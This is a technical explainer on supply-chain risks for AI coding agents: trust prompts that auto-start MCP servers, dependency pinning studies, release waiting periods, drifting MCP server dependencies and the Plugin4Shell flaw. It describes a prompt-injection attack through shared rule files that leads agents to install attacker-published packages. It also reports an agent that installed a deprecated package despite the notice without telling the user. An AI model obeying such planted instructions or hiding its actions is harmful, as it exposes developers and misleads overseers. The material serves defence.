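Many developers rely on a trust prompt instead of a hash list. The first time someone opens a project, the agent asks whether to trust the folder. *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026 by the AI security vendor Adversa AI, examined what happens when the user agrees. In the command-line versions of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and Copilot, a project could start its own MCP servers as soon as the user accepted, before the model had done anything. Each server ran with the developer's full access. All four prompts defaulted to "Yes", so the user only had to press Enter.

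| Tool | Does the prompt warn about MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt warned that the project's MCP declarations could execute code, and it let the user trust the folder without them. The prompt now asks more generally whether the user created or trusts the project. It says Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", although an MCP server can also reach SSH keys and other projects on the same computer.

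The approval step failed because a repository could approve its own programs. One of its files declared the server, and a project setting approved it on the user's behalf. Adversa AI found that Claude Code was more cautious when a project requested a weaker permission mode. For example, it showed a red warning, with exit as the default, when a project requested bypass mode. Anthropic replied that the settings act on different parts of the product and that the warning is an additional layer of defence, so its absence elsewhere doesn't mean a boundary is missing.

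Anthropic declined the report because, under its threat model, a user who trusts a folder consents to all of the configuration in it. It had fixed an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in which servers started before the user answered the prompt. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there but argues that users don't know what they are agreeing to. This criticism is convincing because, although a trusted project will probably run code anyway once the agent starts its tests, a developer who only wants to ask a question about the code has no reason to expect a program to start. A clearer choice was practical, since Claude Code's earlier prompt offered one.

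Adversa AI recommends using managed settings to switch off the automatic approval of project servers, which a single developer can do on one computer. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* quotes the firm's chief technology officer, Alex Polyakov, as saying he hasn't often seen organisations do this. The setting wouldn't prevent SymJack, another attack Adversa AI mentions, in which a disguised file copy writes to the agent's settings through a symbolic link after the user has answered the prompt. A write restriction has to apply to the file's real location to prevent that.

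### Pipelines without a prompt

Automated build services have no user to answer a prompt. Anthropic's official GitHub Action runs Claude Code without a terminal, so no prompt appears, and it enables the project's MCP servers automatically. If a team uses the Action to review pull requests, a stranger can submit one that declares a server, which then starts with access to any credentials in that job. Adversa AI demonstrated this on its own test repository, where the server sent out the job's environment variables, including a dummy secret.

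Google treated a similar weakness in Gemini CLI as a vulnerability. The Hacker News (2026) reports that earlier versions automatically trusted the workspace when they ran without a user, so malicious settings in the project could lead to remote code execution. OSV's *Gemini CLI*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. Version 0.39.1 of the program and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub Action fix it. According to the advisory text reproduced by Mondoo, Gemini CLI now loads a folder's configuration only after someone explicitly trusts the folder, and pipelines that relied on the old behaviour won't load workspace settings until their owners update them.

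Google's change requires someone to decide whether to trust the workspace, but it doesn't ensure that the decision is safe. A maintainer who marks the workspace as trusted in a pipeline for outside contributions also trusts future pull requests. Owner review doesn't prevent this problem, because the agent runs before anyone has approved the change. Adversa AI therefore advises teams to run Claude Code only on branches with reviewed commits and to keep production credentials away from any job that uses it. It also recommends a check that fails when a pull request changes an MCP declaration. The check has to finish before the agent starts, and its rules have to come from the main branch so that the pull request can't change them.

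### Approving a folder, a name or the content

A trust prompt on a developer's computer has a similar weakness. A developer might trust a harmless project, and months later an attacker with a colleague's stolen token could change the command behind one of its MCP servers. When the developer next pulled the latest version and opened the agent, the new command would run without another prompt. Mindgard demonstrated this in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and reported it to their makers in February 2026. Mindgard notes that in Codex, a project's configuration can also influence the sandbox mode and the approval policy.

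All three companies closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. Anthropic argued that trusting a workspace includes trusting its future contents, and that teams should rely on pull requests and code review. OpenAI also warned that repeated prompts would cause approval fatigue, and Google called the behaviour intended. Mindgard objects that the people who can change a repository change over time, so a decision to trust it in January can cover a contractor who joins in July.

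Cursor had a related flaw in 2025, CVE-2025-54136, because it tied approval to a server's name. An attacker could keep the name and replace the command. Cursor released a fix thirteen days after the disclosure and now asks again when the command changes. VS Code also requires confirmation when someone changes a server's configuration. The effect of each design depends on what the approval covers:

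| Approval covers | New server | New command, same name | New script, same command |
|---|---|---|---|
| The folder | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| The server's name | Needs approval | Runs | Runs |
| The content of the declaration | Needs approval | Needs approval | Runs |
| The declaration and the files it refers to | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval |

Codex now uses the third design for hooks. It records a hash of each hook's definition and skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI provides an option to skip this review, intended for automated jobs that check their hooks another way. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) explains that the protection is narrow because the hash doesn't cover the scripts a hook runs, and MCP servers from the project start without a second review once the user has trusted the folder. In Claude Code, a project's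 environment settings could replace a program that runs at startup with one from the repository. Datadog, which sells a product that monitors coding agents, tested Codex 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185, according to its diagram *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review*.

Claude Code already requires developers to approve hooks that their organisation sends from Anthropic's servers. They do this in an interactive session, and have to approve the hooks again if they change. Claude Code doesn't run this check on hooks that arrive in an already trusted repository, although the repository is usually the less trustworthy source.

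OpenAI's concern about fatigue is partly justified. Mindgard replies that projects rarely change their MCP declarations and hooks, so most developers would see no prompts in an ordinary week. But it offers no measurements, and its minimum list of files to hash leaves out instruction files, which teams probably edit more often. Prompts also work only if people read them, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. A signed list would avoid most of these prompts, because the file's owner approves each change once, in the pull request, and each developer's launcher accepts only the approved version.

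## What pinning a dependency does and does not prevent

A project that accepts a range of versions for a package can install a malicious new release even if nobody has edited the project's files. Pinning should prevent this, but developers use the word for at least four practices, some much more protective than others.

### How a range becomes an installed package

npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, reads a manifest called package.json, which gives a version constraint for each package. Most packages number their releases by a convention called semantic versioning. The first number rises when a release breaks existing uses, the second when it adds features and the third when it only fixes bugs. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, show how constraints use this convention:

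| Constraint | What npm may install |
|---|---|
| >=5.0.0 | Any version from 5.0.0 upwards |
| ^8.3.5 | 8.3.5 or later, but below 9.0.0 |
| ~1.21.0 | 1.21.0 or later, but below 1.22.0 |
| 7.5.4 | Only 7.5.4 |

The first three constraints are floating, and the last is a pin. When a developer adds a package with `npm install`, npm by default writes the second of the four, which is floating.

To install a project's packages, npm picks the newest release of each package that fits the constraint in the manifest. It then reads that release's own manifest and does the same for the packages listed there, until nothing is missing. If two packages need the same third package, npm installs one version that suits both if it can find one, and otherwise installs two. The result is the project's dependency graph. The median GitHub repository that He and colleagues studied had 11 direct dependencies and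 150 transitive ones, not counting tools used only in development.

The same manifest can produce a different dependency graph at a later install. An attacker who takes over one of those 161 packages can publish malicious code as a small bug fix, and npm will install it for every project that resolves a matching version range while the release is available.

### Four practices with one name

The simplest way to pin is to write an exact version for each direct dependency in the manifest. The versions of transitive dependencies can still change, because their constraints are in other packages' manifests.

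A lockfile extends the pin to the whole dependency graph, because later installs reuse the versions it records. It protects only the project that contains it. npm ignores a library's lockfile when another project installs the library.

Hash verification compares each downloaded file with the hash in the lockfile. It detects when a registry, mirror or intermediary supplies different content under the same version number. It does not detect malicious content that was already in the file when the package manager first recorded the hash.

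The fourth practice is an install command that refuses to change the lockfile, such as npm's "ci" command or pnpm's frozen-lockfile option. If the manifest and the lockfile disagree, an ordinary install resolves the difference and rewrites the lockfile, whereas a frozen install stops with an error. This matters with agents, which often change lockfiles while doing something else. The table adds one practice at a time:

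| Practice | Malicious new release of a direct dependency | Malicious new release of a transitive dependency | Altered file under an old version number | Agent adds a package to the manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact versions in the manifest | Kept out, unless another package accepts it | Gets in | Gets in | Installs |
| Lockfile without hashes | Kept out | Kept out | Gets in | Installs, and the lockfile changes |
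| Lockfile with hashes | Kept out | Kept out | Kept out | Installs, and the lockfile changes |
| Lockfile with hashes, frozen install | Kept out | Kept out | Kept out | Install stops |

### The argument for pinning

The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Malicious code reaches a project as a new release of a package it already uses.
2. A pin refuses new releases until someone changes it.
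3. Malicious code therefore doesn't reach a project that pins its packages.

In many recent attacks, including the compromised LiteLLM release of March 2026, the malicious code arrived in a new release of a package whose earlier versions were safe. A package that was malicious from its first version, like the library in NVIDIA's demonstration, has no safe earlier version to pin.

Pinning also fails when the developer pins a malicious release. Anyone who created a lockfile while LiteLLM's compromised release was on PyPI could have recorded the malicious version and its correct hash, and every later hash check would have passed.

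The second premise holds only until someone changes the pinned version, which has to happen eventually because researchers keep finding vulnerabilities in old versions. A developer who updates without reviewing the new release takes the same risk as one who never pinned, only less often. Never updating leaves every known flaw in place. Many such flaws are hard to exploit, as He and colleagues point out, whereas a malicious release does harm as soon as it runs. A few more known flaws might therefore be acceptable if pinning kept malicious releases out, but the simplest kind of pinning barely does.

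### A year of npm installs, simulated

He and colleagues tested exact versions for direct dependencies, the first practice in the table. They randomly selected 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories from larger sets of popular, active projects. For each project they made a second manifest with every caret and tilde removed, so that ^8.3.5 became 8.3.5. They then used an npm option that ignores releases after a given date to reconstruct what npm would have installed from each manifest on five dates, 90 days apart, from September 2022 to September 2023. They assumed that nobody edited either manifest in that time.

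| Average per project | Original manifest | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Floating constraints in the graph | 432 | 428 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Packages with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Packages installed in several versions | 22.4 | 23.5 |

The first row is their measure of exposure, since each floating constraint could automatically let in a malicious release. Pinning removed about 1% of these constraints.

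The average conceals a difference between small and large projects. In their statistical model, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of floating constraints (plus one) by about

−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*s*),

where *s* is the number of packages in the graph. For a graph of 20 packages this comes to roughly 23% fewer floating constraints, and for one of 161 packages, about the median repository, to 9% fewer. For 2,000 packages it comes to 13% more. The effect changes sign at 498 packages, a size that 26% of the GitHub repositories reach.

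A pin can add floating constraints because of how npm resolves version conflicts. Suppose a project accepts version 2.0.0 or later of a date library, and its web framework accepts 2.3.0 or later. npm installs one copy, say 2.5.0, for both. If the developer then pins the library at 2.0.0, which is too old for the framework, npm installs 2.0.0 for the project and 2.5.0 for the framework. If an attacker publishes a malicious 2.5.1, it still arrives through the framework. Version 2.0.0 may also depend on helper packages that 2.5.0 had dropped, each with its own version range. Most other package managers must find a single version of the library for the whole project. For those managers, He and colleagues expect pinning to bring a marginal benefit and more conflicts.

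The evidence that this kind of pinning does little good is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The study counts constraints rather than attacks, so a package that two others accept through floating ranges counts twice, although one malicious release may reach the project through either. The simulated pins also used the lowest version that each caret or tilde range allowed. Pinning the currently installed version would probably cause fewer conflicts, at least at first.

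None of this applies to a lockfile, which fixes the version of every package in the dependency graph, whatever ranges the manifests contain. He et al. recommend that application developers commit one, and 44% of the GitHub repositories in their sample did. The paper's title fairly describes exact versions in a manifest, but not pinning in general.

### Pinning at a hundred important packages

Most of a project's dependency graph depends on other people's manifests, so He and colleagues also studied what those people could do to limit an attack. They modelled npm as a network of about 1.6 million packages and simulated an attacker compromising one of the 1,000 most influential packages, chosen at random. With no defence, the average attack reached packages that account for 1.93% of all npm downloads.

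They then assumed that the maintainers of a few well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies and reviewed every update. The best choice of 20 packages reduced the average reach of an attack by 12%, and the best choice of 100 reduced it by 30%. With transitive pinning, in which a package passes its whole pinned dependency graph on to everyone who installs it, the reductions were 51% and 76%. npm would have to change to allow this, because it ignores the lockfiles of installed packages.

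These figures are optimistic because, in the model, the maintainers review each update immediately and recognise every malicious one. Reviewing transitive dependencies would also be far more work for them. The results support spending shared money on a few central packages, but an individual developer can't arrange that and still has to decide when to accept an update.

### Letting a release age

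A waiting period, or cooldown, makes a package manager ignore any release younger than a set age. It relies on other people discovering malicious releases quickly. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish new versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted longer than 2.5 days. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

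He and colleagues cite a much longer figure from 2020, a mean of 209 days before someone reports a malicious package and the registry takes it down. A few packages that go unnoticed for years can raise a mean sharply without moving a median. Santos-Grueiro's incidents also include several very popular packages, where people quickly notice strange behaviour, and are limited to attacks that somebody had discovered and written up. A waiting period therefore works best against a conspicuous attack on a popular package. It offers little protection against an attacker like the one behind the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, who spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust before planting the code.

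Waiting to install a new release can help even if everyone does it, because automated scanners can examine the release as soon as it appears and the wait gives them time to finish. The defence would be weaker if only victims discovered attacks, since nobody would be left to notice them while everyone waited.

Waiting also delays security fixes. A team that needs a fix on its first day can exempt that one version after looking at it.

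### Waiting periods in current tools

npm added a waiting period in February 2026, according to Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* (2026), an article from a company that sells package scanning. JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*, a help page from a vendor of package repositories, explains that in npm 11.10 and later the setting is off until someone turns it on. npm counts in days, pnpm in minutes and Bun, another JavaScript tool, in seconds. A value of 7 is a week in the first and seven minutes in the second, so a developer who copies the number from one tool to another can lose nearly all of the protection.

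pnpm has had a one-day wait by default since version 11, but Santos-Grueiro describes this default as loose. If no release that fits the constraint is old enough, pnpm installs a younger one. Since version 11.1.3, a waiting period that the developer sets explicitly is strict, and pnpm also rechecks the versions already in the lockfile. pnpm 10 checks a version only when it resolves it, so a bad version already in the lockfile stays there.

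Many projects use a bot that proposes dependency updates in pull requests. One such bot, Renovate, applies the waiting period when it writes npm's lockfile, which covers transitive dependencies too. Renovate's *minimum release age* describes an exception, which occurs when the existing lockfile already contains a package that is too new. npm then fails, and Renovate retries without the waiting period and logs a warning. Teams that rely on the waiting period should check for that warning.

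GitHub's Dependabot has offered a waiting period since July 2025. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted the waiting period by the end of April 2026, most commonly setting it to seven days. One more repository had misspelt the setting's name, so its waiting period had no effect. The setting covers only updates that Dependabot proposes, so an agent that runs an install command in the same repository gets the newest release unless the package manager has its own waiting period.

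### The axios attack of 31 March 2026

On that day an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests, from its lead maintainer's npm account. They brought in another package that installed a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control the computer. One was version 0.30.4, which followed the maintainers' own 0.30.3. A strict one-day wait would have kept out both versions.

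Suppose a project needs axios and its manifest accepts 0.30.3 or any later 0.30 release. What an agent installs on 31 March, while the malicious version is available, depends on the project's set-up:

| Set-up | Version installed |
|---|---|
| Range, no lockfile | 0.30.4 |
| Exact version 0.30.3 in the manifest, no lockfile | 0.30.3, plus 0.30.4 if another package's range leads to it |
| Lockfile from the week before, frozen install | 0.30.3 |
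| The same lockfile, but the agent runs an update first | 0.30.4, which the lockfile now records |
| Range, no lockfile, strict one-day wait | 0.30.3 |

In the fourth case, the project had a good lockfile, but the agent replaced it while the malicious release, 0.30.4, was available. A frozen install on 2 April would request 0.30.4 again. The registry no longer has that version, so the install would fail unless a local cache still held a copy. That failure would come too late to protect the computer that ran the update. If the agent had run the same update on 2 April, it would have found only legitimate releases.

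The lockfile protects the project only between updates, so the project relies on the waiting period when someone updates a dependency.

The risk also grows with the number of installs. A project without a lockfile has about a 13% chance of hitting a 3.1-hour window if it resolves its version ranges once a day at a random time, and is certain to hit it if it resolves them every hour. Teams that follow NVIDIA's advice and build a new sandbox for every task install packages many times a day, so they should use frozen installs.

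### Scanning and publication records

A scanner can look for malicious code in a package or match the package against a list of known attacks. The list is of little use in the first hours after a malicious release because, as Santos-Grueiro notes, public advisories often appear only after the registry has removed the release. Scanners that inspect the code can react sooner. Tanaka and colleagues mention research tools that look for suspicious code features and others that compare the published package with its public source code.

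pnpm offers a related check that looks at how a release came about. Many projects publish through an automated build, which can leave a signed record of where the package came from. An attacker with a stolen password or token usually uploads by hand, so the record is missing. If a team turns this check on, pnpm refuses any release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package.

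Santos-Grueiro found that the check would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, all from packages that had published such evidence before. The 17 include all five releases that outlasted, or might have outlasted, a strict one-day wait, so the two measures together would have stopped every release in the sample. For some releases, however, he had to infer that the evidence was missing. The result may not last, because the attackers had enough access to add the evidence to 15 of the 17.

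The check also blocks legitimate releases. With pnpm 10.29.3, 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages failed to install at their latest version. In 14 cases the cause was semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an older version of the package. A program can't distinguish that fix from an attack using publication records alone.

Applied to the axios incident, the check refuses the maintainers' harmless 0.30.3 as well as the attacker's 0.30.4. A team that responded by exempting all of axios, rather than only 0.30.3, would have admitted the attacker's version too. Santos-Grueiro found 290 public repositories that exempt whole packages.

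### Blocking install scripts

Many packages include a script that runs during installation, for example to compile a component for the user's computer. An attacker can use such a script to run code before anyone imports the package. A developer posting on Hacker News as postalcoder notes that pnpm and Bun don't run these scripts by default and that npm has a setting to ignore them.

Blocking install scripts stops attacks that depend on them, and a project can still allow the few packages that need them. The block doesn't cover a package's ordinary code, which is where NVIDIA's library carried its attack. When people run a project, hours or days may pass between installing a package and using it, and somebody may report the attack before then. A coding agent often installs a package and runs the tests within a minute, which leaves little time for a report.

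### Versions chosen by agents

Pinning does not correct a poor choice of version, and agents now make many of these choices. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, analysed 117,062 dependency changes in GitHub pull requests. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Moving to it required a major upgrade, the kind most likely to break existing code, in 37% of the agents' cases and 13% of the people's.

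The agents' pull requests introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, while the people's pull requests fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. The agents and the people may have been working on different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that an agent would do worse than a person on the same task.

Models do much worse when they choose versions from memory. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow. When the prompt asked for a version number beside each imported package, the models specified at least one vulnerable version in 37% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model. Most of these vulnerabilities had been publicly reported before the model's training data ended. The models also tended to choose the same versions. For numpy, a package for numerical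 work, 43% of all their answers named release 1.24.3.

These rates are far above Singla and colleagues' 2.46% because Wang and colleagues used only packages with at least one recorded vulnerability and counted whole tasks instead of single choices. Their models also had no tools, whereas an agent can look up current versions in the registry. The results are a reasonable guide to what happens when an agent writes a version number without looking it up.

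GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of packages when it had to write one beside each import, but for only 6% when it wrote a requirements file, the usual Python manifest. The same model can therefore leave a project with old, vulnerable pins or with no pins at all, depending on the requested format.

Telling an agent in the prompt to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying the versions from an outside source substantially reduced the number of vulnerable choices. A team could apply this by having a program select the newest release that is past the waiting period and has no known vulnerability. Telling an agent to always use the latest version would avoid old pins, but it would also lead the agent to choose a release like axios 0.30.4.

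### Packages chosen by an attacker

An attacker can also influence which package the agent chooses. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which someone adds a passage to an instruction file and shares the file online, where developers look for ready-made ones. The passage leads the agent to replace a well-known package with one the attacker has published. The team tested substitutes for ten popular Python packages across eight agent frameworks and 13 models, and they report high success rates, including against agents other than the one they used to develop the passage. Existing prompt injection detectors either missed most of the altered files or raised many false alarms.

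None of the four pinning practices detects this attack. The package is new to the project, so there is no earlier version to keep. An ordinary install adds it to the lockfile with a correct hash, and the lockfile then preserves it. A waiting period helps only if the package is recent, but an attacker can publish it months before sharing the instruction file.

A frozen install does block a new package, because the package isn't in the lockfile, but only if the agent can't switch to an ordinary install. Waiting periods have the same weakness because, according to JFrog's page, a value on npm's command line overrides the one in the project's settings. When a release is too new, npm's error message also suggests that the version may not exist, which could prompt an agent to look for a workaround.

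The limits therefore have to be outside the agent's control. A team can make the manifest and lockfile read-only except in tasks that concern dependencies. It can also run its own package registry, which offers only approved packages past a certain age, and block the sandbox from reaching any other registry. Someone has to approve each new package by name, which takes time but happens much less often than approving commands.

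An agent that can't install a package may still copy the package's code into the project. The lockfile won't list the copied code, so update bots and scanners that read lockfiles won't report its vulnerabilities. Reviewers should ask where a large block of unfamiliar code came from, even when the list of dependencies hasn't changed.

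## Pinning the agent's own plugins and tool servers

A project's lockfile covers the packages that the project's code needs. The agent also depends on plugins, skills and MCP servers. Like packages, these come from third parties and change over time, but the project's manifest doesn't list them. A team can therefore pin every package in its project and still use an agent whose tools have changed since the last session.

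The declaration for a local MCP server often has the harness run a launcher, such as npx for JavaScript or uvx for Python, which downloads a package from a public registry and starts it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) explains why security tools miss the download. A dependency scanner has no dependency file to read, and a software inventory finds no installed application. A monitor on the computer records only a trusted program installing a public package, which looks routine.

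### How plugins reach an agent

A plugin is a bundle of skills, hooks, scripts and MCP declarations that a developer installs as one unit. Developers usually find plugins in a marketplace, a catalogue that points to the git repositories holding the code. The blog post *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, published a shared plugin format on 6 August 2026. A single plugin, safe or malicious, could therefore spread more easily between products.

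According to Red Hat's guide *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (August 2026), a plugin's hooks and scripts run with the user's full permissions, and its skill files become part of the model's instructions. A plugin can also declare an MCP server at a web address. Pinning the plugin doesn't pin that server, and whoever runs it can change its responses at any time without a commit.

According to the guide, Claude Code's marketplace offered no pinning by content hash, so reinstalling a plugin fetched whatever was on the repository's default branch at the time. But *Plugin4Shell*, a report from AIR, which sells its own marketplace and filter for agent add-ons, describes marketplaces that pin plugins to a reviewed commit. Both accounts can be right if recording a commit is optional, so a developer should check whether each plugin's marketplace entry includes one.

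### Declarations that name no version

Developers can name an exact version in an MCP declaration, but many leave it out. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in public GitHub repositories. Kapner also wrote Red Hat's guide.

They started with 9,295 candidates, which they found through GitHub topics, README files, curated lists and plugin marketplaces. They dropped 3,065 that had no agent configuration, 1,633 that had only instruction files and 1,322 that had too few components, along with about a hundred duplicates and failed scans. That left 3,171 repositories of two kinds:

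- A skill collection has at least five skills and nothing else except instruction files. There were 511.
- A setup is any other repository with at least two kinds of component, such as skills and hooks. There were 2,660.

In 260 setups, at least one MCP declaration named a package without a version. That is 24.5% of the 1,063 setups with MCP configuration and 9.8% of all setups, most of which declare no MCP servers. The rate may be higher among setups that use a launcher, because the 1,063 presumably include some whose servers run from a local program or a web address and need no package version.

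The count seems reliable. The scanner found 961 unpinned declarations in 272 setups, and a second program found all 961 again in fresh copies of the repositories. The team then excluded 12 setups whose declarations were, for example, test data or templates. Including them would raise the rate only to 25.6%.

A model judged the doubtful cases, and one author reviewed the findings by hand. Across all the types of problem in the study, the author agreed with 93.3% of the recorded labels, but with only 70.7% of those the model had decided. Nobody systematically looked for declarations that the scanner had missed. The sample also over-represents repositories that advertise their agent tools, and it gives popular and obscure setups equal weight.

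Launchers can reuse a cached copy, so an unpinned declaration doesn't bring in new code at every start. Declaring an exact version doesn't necessarily make a server safe. Kapner and colleagues didn't examine transitive dependencies, so a server with an exact version passed their check even if every package it depends on could change.

### One release, fifteen sets of dependencies

Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found an MCP server of this kind on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. The configuration named one fixed release and never changed, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software development kit.

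One community server's project had a lockfile with hashes, but uvx didn't use it. The launcher installed the server as a package, so it looked for versions that satisfied the package's declared dependencies and ignored the lockfile in the source repository. npm likewise ignores a library's lockfile when another project installs the library. Each time uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it chose versions of roughly 60 packages afresh from PyPI.

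Most starts used a cached copy instead of triggering a rebuild. One server started 162 times in a week, and Lagermann found 19 builds of the same release in the cache, or roughly one new build every two days. At that rate, a malicious release online for 3.1 hours, the median in Santos-Grueiro's sample, has about a 7% chance of coinciding with a rebuild. The risk grows with the number of servers and incidents. These servers also had a lot of access, making more than 1,600 connections in one week to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

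FutureSearch describes how a compromised LiteLLM release reached a developer's computer. The company's own MCP server, by then mostly deprecated, depended on LiteLLM without pinning a version. Cursor loaded the server automatically through uvx, which fetched the compromised release. The developer didn't have to run an install command.

Lagermann also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and Corelight's lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at every install or image build. These 23 servers differ widely in exposure, since one that someone installs once a year changes far less often than one that a launcher rebuilds every two days. The count also can't be compared with Kapner and colleagues' 24.5%, because they checked whether a version was specified for the server itself.

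### Freezing a server

To stop the changes, Corelight froze five servers:

1. It pinned each server to one commit.
2. It installed the server once, from a lockfile with hashes.
3. It changed the configuration to start the installed program directly, without a launcher.
4. It turned off update checks.

Over the next two weeks, the five servers started 457 times, and each one's list of installed packages still matched the list from installation day. A direct start downloads nothing, so this was expected, but it shows that none of the five replaced its own packages. The comparison would not have detected edits to files inside an installed package.

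Kapner and colleagues mention another way to pin a server, which is to run it from a container image and name the image by its digest, a hash of its content. The image already contains the dependencies, so the digest covers them too. How much can change therefore depends on how the configuration starts the server:

| How the configuration starts the server | Can the server's own code change? | Can its dependencies change? |
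|---|---|---|
| Launcher, package name only | Yes | Yes |
| Launcher, exact version | No | Yes |
| Direct start after one install from a lockfile with hashes | No | No |
| Container image named by its digest | No | No, unless the server downloads packages when it starts |
| Web address of a remote server | Yes | Yes |

Frozen packages go out of date. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of these were important for security. Lagermann recommends following the maintainers' advice on updates. He checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if he finds one. Few teams will do this for servers they only use. But a scheduled job could prepare a new lockfile, with a waiting period for new releases, and leave the old version running until someone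 approves the change.

An update schedule doesn't help if the maintainers have stopped publishing fixes. The security company Glow Labs examined transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server. In 98% of them, the agent appears to have recalled the package name from its training data. When one developer asked for a GitHub server, the agent chose an old reference server from Anthropic, even though GitHub maintains its own. The sample contains only sessions with a deprecated server, so it doesn't show how often agents choose one.

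Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in the old reference servers. In the worst, planted text can make a server built to control a web browser start any program on the computer. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. According to Help Net Security, npm has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025. npm won't let an owner remove a package that people still download this often.

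If an abandoned server has a vulnerability, no fix will come whether or not the team pins it, so the team has to replace the server. Telling the agent to check a package before installing it isn't reliable. In one session, the agent read npm's deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user. An administrator can set a list of permitted MCP servers, which doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

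### Plugin4Shell

A git commit hash should be a stronger pin than a version number, because git computes it from the commit's content. This helps only if a program checks the files it received against the hash. AIR found in May 2026 that when Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed plugins, they requested the commit that the marketplace had pinned but never checked that the files they received matched it.

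Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, git could interpret the pinned hash as a label chosen by the repository's owner instead of as a commit. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit, but a later step could replace it. The agent could install code that nobody had reviewed even when the marketplace's review and the recorded pin were both correct.

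Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the missing check, which takes one line of code to add. After git has put the files in place, the agent should look up which commit is there, compare it with the pin and stop if the two differ.

The attack required no action from a user who already had the plugin. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moved the pin to a newer commit, the agent repeated the faulty step and could install the attacker's code. The attacker still needed control of the repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and changing it later or by taking over someone else's. AIR says that, by its own count, repository takeovers had affected 925 skills used by 134,000 agents. The firm also advertises that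 its customers were not exposed to Plugin4Shell.

AIR told all four vendors in June 2026 and published its findings on 17 September. Their responses differed:

| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix by 21 September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the program and won't fix it |

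On 6 October, Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gave the same two version numbers for Claude Code and Codex. Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which doesn't have the pinning system that the attack exploits. Switching avoids this flaw, but users will need another way to keep a plugin at a reviewed version.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, answered that its platform doesn't allow branches or tags whose names imitate commit hashes. According to the Italian news site IlSoftware.it, the researchers replied that Copilot also supports repositories on other hosts. Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers allow such names. GitHub's rule does protect Copilot users whose plugins all come from GitHub, so limiting plugins to that host is a sensible precaution until Microsoft releases a fix. This precaution doesn't help with Gemini CLI, where the attack uses a branch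 name that doesn't look like a commit hash. AIR argues that marketplaces can't solve the problem either, because the agent interprets the pin on the user's computer.

### Checking what was installed

In Corelight's lab and in Plugin4Shell, the configuration named the right version, and reading it would have revealed nothing wrong. A pin is a request for one version. To know whether the request succeeded, someone has to compare the installed files, including those of the dependencies, with the version that the team approved. The checks differ in how much they cover:

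| Check | Server declared without a version | Exact version, changing dependencies | Different code in place of the pinned commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the configuration | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Compare the installed commit with the pin | Has no pin to compare | Misses it | Detects it |
| Compare the list of installed packages with the approved list | Detects a change | Detects a change | Misses it if the packages stay the same |
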